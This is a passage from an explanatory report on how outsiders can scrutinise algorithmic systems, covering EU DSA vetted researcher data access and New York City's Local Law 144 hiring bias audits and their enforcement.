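| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |
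| Provide access | Platform | The date in the reasoned request |

If every stage takes the maximum time allowed, about 33 weeks pass between the application and the end of mediation. A platform can also go to court at any point. In Ireland, it can appeal against the reasoned request under the Broadcasting Act, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

The platform either transfers the data to the researchers or lets them work with it in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that records each user's actions and prevents data from leaving. The platform must also supply whatever the researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks, change logs and documents on the system's architecture. It may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows the restriction. The operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power for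 the project. If a regulator approved the request, a team could search embeddings for traces of religion or health under these conditions.

### A refusal in Ireland

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is the fullest public account of a vetted request, and describes an application that failed. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team asked for posts that TikTok's research interface did not supply reliably, and for non-public material such as reported content, records of sharing outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines.

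The team filed with the Dutch regulator and received a refusal from the Irish one on 19 February 2026, around the end of the 80 working days. It had failed on five of seven criteria:

- It had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers.
- It had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
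- It had not sufficiently justified the data and the time frames.
- It had not explained well enough what it would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The first failure came from an oversight by researchers who worked full time at universities: their supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which would make the decision. It accepts only English and Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but found that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion in a procedure governed by Irish law. Two of its members had even taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work.

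Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had applied before regulators published much of their guidance, partly to test the procedure, and they now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Their view is generous to the Irish regulator, since news of its guidance for applicants appeared on 20 February, a day after the refusal (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026).

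Most of the five grounds would have applied equally to a request about a feed that ranks posts by date. Learned representations matter more for the fourth ground. A researcher studying a written ranking rule could ask for the rule itself, which contains no personal data, but a researcher studying what a learned recommender promotes is likely to need records of what many individual people saw. Needing these records makes it harder to show that the request is proportionate and raises the standard of security that the university must meet.

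### Applications and approvals to the end of 2026

National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said the applications were being assessed and gave no figures for approvals or refusals. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, describes the Irish regulator's first reasoned request as still to come.

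Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg on 16 September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4), according to the notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She said regulators went through several rounds of questions with researchers before they would consider approval. Researchers who want to study several platforms need a separate application for each. No news of an approval had followed by early December.

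One source seems to contradict this. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. In its own account, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch mentions only an application, which it filed with the German regulator in the first week of the new rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant that the group was using the application procedure, since Weller's statement came later and covered all applications.

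AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. Google could answer with a table of counts, without anyone having to interpret the model that writes the summaries. The group had filed an earlier request, about chatbots and the European elections, on 17 February 2024, the day Article 40(4) was supposed to start working. It then waited 20 months for the delegated act to take effect.

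Because no requests have been approved, we don't know whether platforms would hand over useful evidence about learned models. Researchers have so far been held up at an earlier stage by paperwork, a slow procedure and a heavy load on one national regulator. A low approval rate in the first year might also reflect inexperience on both sides. Still, the vetted route produced no published finding about any recommender while auditors completed their second and third rounds of reports.

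### What platforms count as "data"

Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", so even an approved researcher may disagree with the platform about what the request covers. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by narrowing the word to predefined, aggregated, anonymised and numerical datasets. Annabell compared the legal texts with the data catalogues that platforms began to publish in November 2025 and with ten company comments on the draft rules, which were submitted in late 2024 and covered 15 of the 25 designated services.

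Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said platforms should not have to create new data, for example by building software to log something they do not already record.

Annabell is mainly concerned about researchers in the humanities and social sciences, who may need documents and other material that does not fit into a table. For learned recommenders, Meta's argument could matter most. A recommender may score thousands of posts just before a feed loads, then discard the scores. If a researcher asked for them, the platform could reply that they do not exist. The delegated act accepts this as a possible reason for lacking access if the platform substantiates it. A researcher could recalculate the scores from a written rule and its inputs, but for a learned model would also need the exact weights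 in use at that moment.

The catalogues are supposed to list the data researchers can request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and interfaces that already existed, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mainly numerical measures. Zalando, a fashion retailer, offers the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. Shein's entries, which often begin "data on", are so vague that they might accidentally support broad requests. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

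Applicants may request data that a company's catalogue omits. Under the delegated act, catalogues need not be complete and do not bind applicants. But applicants must describe the data and justify needing them, which is difficult when they have to guess what the company stores.

### What a recommender's source code reveals

Companies can also open a recommender to scrutiny by publishing source code, as X has done. Readers of X's code could find choices that the company's staff had written into it, such as the share of posts from followed accounts. Readers can learn much less from code about which posts reach a user when a trained model chooses them.

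Suppose a network predicts how likely a viewer is to like each post and how likely they are to reply, and the feed puts the highest scores first:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply)

If a ranking formula values a reply ten times as much as a like, post A, with a predicted 10% chance of a like and 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and appears first. Readers of the published code could see the formula and criticise how much it values replies. However, the predictions depend on the network's weights, which the company can leave out of the release. If the network has learned that insults draw replies from this viewer, insulting posts will rise in the feed although no line of code mentions insults. The same code with a network trained on different users' behaviour might put post A first.

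The design of the network also affects how much a reader can learn from the published code. If engineers give the network named features, such as an author's follower count or whether a post contains a video, the reader knows which facts it can use. If they instead feed the sequence of the viewer's past actions to a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, the code may name little more than "history" as an input, because the network learns in training which parts of the history matter. A company that replaced named features with a transformer could publish as much code as before and reveal less about its feed.

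If the company also published the weights, a researcher could run the model on invented histories and record what it ranked first, which would be a much stronger test than reading code. The researcher would still need real histories to know what the model shows real people, and the results would become outdated when the company retrained the model.

A/B tests avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose X showed 100,000 randomly chosen users a feed in which a reply counted five times as much as a like, instead of ten times, and insulting posts fell from 8% to 5% of what those users saw. Comparing them with other users would show the effect of changing the formula without anyone having to interpret an embedding. Researchers asked for such results when the Commission consulted on the delegated act, and the final text mentions them. A vetted researcher would probably find out more about a learned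 recommender from these results than from its code. Their main weakness is that the platform decides what to test and what to measure. A company that measures only clicks and viewing time may have no data on whether a change made teenagers more anxious.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Platforms objected strongly to the access rules while the Commission was drafting them. They described their data as highly sensitive and doubted that researchers would handle it carefully. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because a log of everything a person watched can reveal more than the data a platform sells. The platforms can also cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an academic's app.

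The delegated act states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation to share the data. This gives the platform a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for sharing even sensitive categories such as health data, so it cannot refuse simply by citing the GDPR. The researchers need their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the privacy risks. The home regulator can consult data protection authorities and require a secure processing environment.

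The delegated act treats trade secrets similarly. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. For example, a company that feared a competitor might copy its ranking model could ask that researchers work on the company's servers under a confidentiality agreement.

Security is a more serious objection for a recommender, because spammers who knew which signals raise a post's ranking could imitate them. The regulator must consider whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already reduce the risk. A platform that thinks the accompanying documents are too dangerous to share must notify the regulator and, where possible, offer alternative information. This exception could become important for learned models, because a platform might call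 the architecture documents that a researcher needs dangerous. No regulator has yet had to rule on such a case.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have no section on Article 40, so the delegated act still provides the answers to the platforms' privacy objections. But the Board does ask data protection authorities and DSA regulators to consult each other, which could help a coordinator that is unsure about a request.

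They also set the standard that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while that user has chosen a feed without profiling. An outsider could hardly check this without internal data. Someone with a test account can see whether the feed changes, but the platform could still be updating the user's embedding in the background for when they switch back. A regulator could check this from the platform's records of when it last updated the embedding, without interpreting the embedding's numbers.

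### Public data and the fine against X

Researchers have had more success with public data, though it depends on the platform. The Weizenbaum Institute's DSA 40 Collaboratory collects researchers' reports of their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a March 2026 talk by the project's LK Seiling and Sophia Graf, according to which X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters. Researchers who had a bad experience may be more likely to report it, but that alone would not explain such a large difference between the two platforms.

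Some platforms rejected applications on grounds that the Act does not allow. Google, for example, accepted only researchers based in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA*. Other platforms demanded information that the Act does not require. Researchers also compared the data that platforms supplied after approval with data they had scraped (copied from pages automatically), and repeatedly found the official data incomplete and unreliable. These comparisons needed no access to a model, and the faults they exposed were in ordinary databases and application forms.

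A researcher whose request is refused can complain to a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission does not decide individual cases, but it uses complaints to look for systematic breaches. As of October 2026, according to Peers, the case law had not clarified whether private parties, such as researchers, can enforce the Act against a platform in court.

The Commission has opened proceedings that include access to public data against four companies:

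| Company | Progress on researchers' access to public data |
|---|---|
| AliExpress | The Commission accepted binding commitments in June 2025 |
| X | Preliminary finding in July 2024, then a fine in December 2025 |
| Meta | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |

The €120 million fine against X, the first under the Act, concerned several transparency duties, including access to public data. In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and data-access duties and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has until January 2027, two and a half years after the preliminary finding. It is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced that it will join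 the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes commitments Meta has since offered on the related issue of how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

The Commission has thus used its powers to enforce access to data that any visitor to a platform can see. It is also responsible for enforcing vetted access, and it promised in May 2026 to monitor platforms closely. However, a platform cannot breach its duty to provide vetted access until a regulator sends it a reasoned request.

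### ChatGPT from January 2027

Article 40 will apply to OpenAI, which builds frontier models, from January 2027. ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 was based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the rules will cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They add that even if it does not, the design and training of the underlying model affect which sources ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites. If the Commission agrees, vetted researchers could ask for data on how the model does this.

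The route for public data may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying social media. Researchers can collect posts on X because many people can see them, but a ChatGPT answer usually appears only to the person who asked. The "publicly accessible" data might therefore be little more than shared conversations and answers researchers generate themselves. To find out what ChatGPT tells millions of other people, they would need non-public data through Article 40(4).

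## What does New York City's hiring bias audit measure?

New York City's bias audit compares how often a hiring tool favours applicants of different sexes and races. An auditor can do this without examining the model's internals, but the comparison doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees or how it treats older and disabled applicants. Many published audits also lack data on the race or sex of a large share of applicants.

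### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules define the last condition narrowly, so an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

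If an employer gives a model's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, a phone call 35% and a work sample 25%, it needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, although the model is the same. Two employers using the same model can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing Work*, for which they interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. They add that the law excludes scorecards with hand-set weights, even if someone set the weights to discriminate.

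An employer's official weighting may also understate a tool's influence. In Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade press article from September 2023, a lawyer explains that recruiters often don't review all the lowest-ranked applications by hand. The ranking effectively decides the outcome for applicants whose applications aren't reviewed. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to search a CV database for people who have not applied.

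### How the auditor calculates the ratio

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group that the tool moved forward or put in a given class. The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 applicants in one group and 90 of 300 in another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish that category's numbers.

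US regulators have long used a benchmark called the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The example's ratio of 0.75 falls below this benchmark, and the tool would have needed to select six more people from the second group to reach 0.80. The rule is a rough guide, because a court can find discrimination above 0.80 and an employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio.

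Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio, and one of the city's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Auditors still feel pressure to treat 0.80 as a target. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called 0.80 a flawed standard that they had to address because their clients wanted to reduce legal risk.

The city compares each group's rate with that of the highest-scoring group, which can make the results unreliable. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally choose the protected group before looking at the data, and that the city's method undermines the statistical test. When an audit divides a few hundred people into 14 combinations of sex and race, the highest rate may belong to a tiny group that did well by chance. In the city's example, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which tied them for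 the highest rate, so their rate is the standard for every other group.

### Scores and the median

Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. The impact ratio uses scoring rates in place of selection rates.

Employers rarely interview the top half of applicants. Suppose groups A and B have 500 applicants each, and 250 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 of them belong to group A, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33. An audit could comply with the law and still miss this gap. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median for this reason and recommends measuring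 disparities across the whole range of scores. An audit of a hand-written scorecard would have the same flaw.

How auditors treat scores tied at the median also affects the result. The city's rules require them to count scores above the median, but some count scores at or above it. Suppose a tool scores applicants in half-point steps and the median is 3.5. In group A, 30% of applicants score above 3.5 and 35% score exactly 3.5. In group B, the figures are 20% and 43%. Counting scores above the median gives rates of 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. Counting scores at or above it gives 65% and 63%, a ratio of 0.97.

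### How pooled data can mislead

An audit may combine data from many employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool.

Combining employers can hide a disparity or even reverse it. In the example below, group B's impact ratio is 0.75 at each employer.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group with the lower rate |
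|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer 1** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | B, ratio 0.75 |
| **Employer 2** | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | B, ratio 0.75 |
| **Both together** | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | A, ratio 0.63 |

Group B appears better off in the pooled figures because most of its members applied to employer 1, which selects far more people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor could avoid it by calculating the ratio separately for each employer and job, but the law does not require that, and the smaller samples would make each ratio less reliable.

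Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much data in an employer's posted audit came from that employer. They found that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably included results from the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers may explain this, and it is legal. But an applicant to JetBlue who reads a pooled audit learns how the tool performed across an unknown mix of companies and jobs.

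### What the ratio leaves out

*Eightfold Matching Model* (2025), by the recruitment software company Eightfold AI, describes a typical learned hiring tool. The company's model takes in the text of CVs and job descriptions, along with job titles, skills and education, and predicts how well a candidate matches a job on a scale from 0 to 5. The description doesn't mention embeddings, but an auditor doesn't need them to calculate the impact ratio, which requires only each candidate's score and demographic group.

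An auditor can't tell from the same spreadsheet why a ratio is low. Women might score lower because fewer of them have a certificate that the job requires, because the model has learned to mark down career breaks, or because it uses the wording of CVs as a proxy for sex. An auditor could find the reason by reading a scorecard. Learned representations weaken the audit mainly because finding the reason in a learned model takes further tests, which the law doesn't require.

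A good impact ratio is not evidence that a tool is valid, meaning that its scores predict who will do the job well. A program that scored applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but in a large sample it would get good audit results, with impact ratios close to 1.00.

The law also doesn't require auditors to examine age, disability, pregnancy or religion, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required categories. According to earlier research they describe, industry lobbying helped keep the law focused on race and sex. The omission is unrelated to learned representations, though disability would be hard to audit anyway because employers seldom have reliable records of it.

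Eightfold's customers can also change candidates' scores by calibrating the requirements for a job. In the tests behind BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), Eightfold set no specific calibration. The audit therefore doesn't show what happens when, for example, a bank calibrates the system to favor candidates who resemble its current analysts.

### What auditors received

The law requires employers to get an audit, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted requests because they wanted to protect their systems or sensitive data, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data. Another described clients who were "frugal" with data until early results indicated a problem, then gave full access.

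Some clients had no demographic data because they considered questions about race and sex too sensitive to ask applicants. Some of them argued that, without this data, their tools could not be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing information, but interviewees said that it still happened, often based on applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female, but that assumption can't show whether a tool favours men.

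Auditors also have wide discretion over which records to use. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's dataset that "would give stellar results". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection allows employers to limit the data to a certain period or region, as long as the audit explains why.

BABL AI, which audits Eightfold, has companies test their own models and then checks the evidence they submit against published criteria. Its staff describe this method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024). They argue that an auditor who ran the tests would be less able to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. For the 2025 audit, BABL AI inspected documents and samples of Eightfold's test data, interviewed employees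 and watched some of the analysis. This was an assurance audit, in which BABL AI checked Eightfold's measurement of its model's behaviour, and it was much closer to the EU platform audits than the term "bias audit" suggests.

Verification can catch errors if the auditor recalculates the results. The 2025 report gives scoring rates of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women, which make an impact ratio of 0.960, but the report prints 0.932. Eightfold still passed the criterion that its calculations were accurate. The error makes the model look slightly worse than it was, so it is unlikely to be deliberate, but dividing the men's rate by the women's would have revealed it.

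BABL AI examines more than the law requires. It checks whether someone at the company is responsible for managing bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. A tool with a ratio below 0.80 can still meet the criterion for a "pass" if the company explains the possible causes.

### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The type of data was unclear in the rest.

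In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. In about 40% of the result sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), gives a more favourable impression. It found 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.80, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because one low ratio is enough to put a report with about 30 ratios among the audits with a problem, and small groups can produce low ratios by chance.

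The early audits that Fleischer-Black compared show how much pool size matters. The table also includes the two latest audits of Eightfold's matching model. *Our bias audit results, published in full* (Eightfold AI, 2026) describes one of them.

| Audit | Applications | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2023 | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| Morgan Stanley, using Eightfold, 2023 | 263,064 | 0.903 |
| NBC Universal, pooled with other employers, 2023 | 4.1 million | 0.82 |
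| The Hartford, 2023 | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 |
| Frito-Lay, 2023 | Not published | 0.62 |
| Eightfold Matching Model, pooled, 2025 | 21.5 million with known gender | 0.907 |
| Eightfold Matching Model, pooled, 2026 | 23.8 million with known gender | 0.880 |

The Hartford's auditor warned that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless", so the company's result is weak evidence of discrimination. Eightfold's results are much less vulnerable to chance, but they are averages over many employers and jobs. In the 2026 audit, Hispanic women had the highest scoring rate, 70.5%, and Asian women and White men had the lowest, about 62%. At Morgan Stanley in 2023, Black men had the lowest ratio. This contrast is a good reason not to rely on the pooled figures alone, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently at different employers, because the periods differ.

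### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

The largest gap in Eightfold AI's results is the people they leave out. For the 2026 gender calculation, Eightfold excluded 75.0 million records, about 76% of the total, because the applicant's gender was unknown. For race, it excluded 85.6 million, or about 85%. Some applicants' race or sex was also unknown in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

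To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates a group could have if every unknown applicant belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (known members + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (known members + unknown)

In Eightfold's 2026 audit, about 8.1 million of 13.4 million men scored at or above the median. Another 75.0 million applicants were people whose sex was unknown. If all of them were men who scored below the median, the rate for men would be 8.1 ÷ 88.4, or 9%. If all of them were men who scored at or above it, the rate would be 94%. Dividing these rates by the published rate for women gives a possible range of 0.15 to 1.50 for men's impact ratio.

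Neither extreme is plausible. Gerchick and colleagues chose the assumption to demonstrate the problem, and under it 70% of the published ratios they could check might have true values below 0.80. When they instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for a ratio slightly above 0.80 to be reassuring.

Vendors could reduce the uncertainty with data they already have, the scores of applicants who did not state their race or sex. The law requires only a count of these applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing their scoring rate as a separate group. If that rate were close to everyone else's, the extreme cases would be impossible.

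Test data can be worse than missing data. Some auditors in the study generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't show how a tool treats applicants, and they usually give every group a similar rate. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. The city requires auditors to explain where test data came from but sets no other standards for them.

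### Experiments that change only the applicant

An impact ratio compares groups of different people, so it can't isolate the effect of a name. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Based on experience alone, a tool would select 50 men and 60 women, but it scores CVs with women's names lower and selects 50 of each. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the selection rates are equal. If a tester resubmitted the women's CVs under men's names, the tool would select 60 of them instead of 50.

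*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports this kind of experiment on embedding models, which rank CVs by how closely their embeddings match a job description's. The researchers used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%. The researchers controlled the rest of the CV, so differences in applicants' experience can't explain the result.

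An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. These effects could change a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points. If a tool selected 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.94, well above four-fifths, so an ordinary bias audit would not reveal a problem. The two studies also differ on which sex benefits, which suggests that employers can't assume one model's bias will match another's.

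The same method works for traits that the city's audit does not cover. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, asked GPT-4 to rank a CV against an improved version that added a disability-related award, scholarship, panel talk and membership. GPT-4 was biased against the improved version. The researchers needed only pairs of CVs and permission to query the model, not records of real applicants' disabilities.

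These experiments tested general-purpose models using instructions the researchers wrote, so they don't show how a particular employer's tool treats its applicants. A name also leaves out many other details in a CV that may reveal race or sex, while historical data include those details. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and the city's rules set only minimum requirements, so an auditor could add a name test to the impact ratio.

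A recent audit did something similar because there was too little historical data. Eightfold also sells an interviewer built on language models, which asks candidates questions aloud, transcribes their answers and scores the transcript. For BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), Eightfold had a language model play job candidates with 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidates' names signalled their race. Impact ratios across combinations of race and sex ranged from 0.939 to 1.000. Each combination had 119 interviews, and the largest gap between combinations was five interviews.

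The result is modest evidence that names alone do not greatly change the scores. BABL AI cautioned that real interviews may differ from the synthetic ones. The test did not vary accents, so it could not show whether the software transcribes some speakers less accurately and scores them lower as a result. Eightfold could test this without interpreting the model's internal numbers, by having people with different accents read the same answers aloud.

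## How many employers were audited, and what did enforcement find?

Nobody knows how many New York employers needed a bias audit, so the compliance rate is unknown. Researchers who checked 391 employers in late 2023 found 18 audit reports, and a wider search by Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 by November 2024. State auditors called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. A year later, the city did not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144.

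### The search for audit reports

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They looked for a published audit summary and a notice telling applicants that an automated tool will assess them, both of which the law requires.

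| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With open jobs in New York City** | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| **Without open jobs there** | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| **All** | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and a real applicant would probably give up sooner. Some reports were in website footers or among privacy notices and diversity statements.

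The sample overrepresented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. The true number of notices is probably higher than the number they found.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. The employer may have no automated tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a finished audit.

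The city defines the tools covered by the law narrowly, so an employer can avoid the audit by giving a tool's score less weight than some other criterion. Applicants can't see those weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

This problem would arise with any tool, whether or not it used learned representations, if the company using it could decide whether the law applied. The researchers suggest covering every system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An employer could then no longer escape the law by changing how much weight it gives the result. They also want employers to file reports in one public repository, though outsiders would still need to know which employers had such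 a system.

### Audits that employers kept private

Almost all the impact ratios the students found were above the four-fifths benchmark, but auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer with a poor result has a reason not to publish it. A low ratio could give useful evidence to people suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year.

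Selective publication can make tools look much fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 get a low ratio. If only 10 of those 50 publish their results, but 40 of the other 50 do, a low ratio will appear in 20% of published reports instead of 50%.

The researchers could not prove that this had happened. They knew of one employer that had removed a report with low ratios before the study began, but that employer may have stopped using the tool. Many of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included low ratios, so fear of lawsuits didn't stop every employer from publishing them.

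### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

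According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. City staff could have spotted many such problems by comparing the reports with a checklist, without access to a model. The department had a formal enforcement workbook but didn't use it for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

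The department took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it could not have found an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

For those cases the department relied on complaints. It received two in two years, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. State auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and nine never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

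A better hotline might not help much, because an applicant who receives no notice usually cannot know that software scored their CV, let alone how much the score counted. The student survey interpreted the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

### The city's reply and enforcement in 2026

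The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said its investigations would use interviews, system documents and demonstrations of tools, which would give it more access than a published summary does.

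The department declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt report that it cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department had mostly looked at employers that published audits, and its hotline was losing complaints about the rest.

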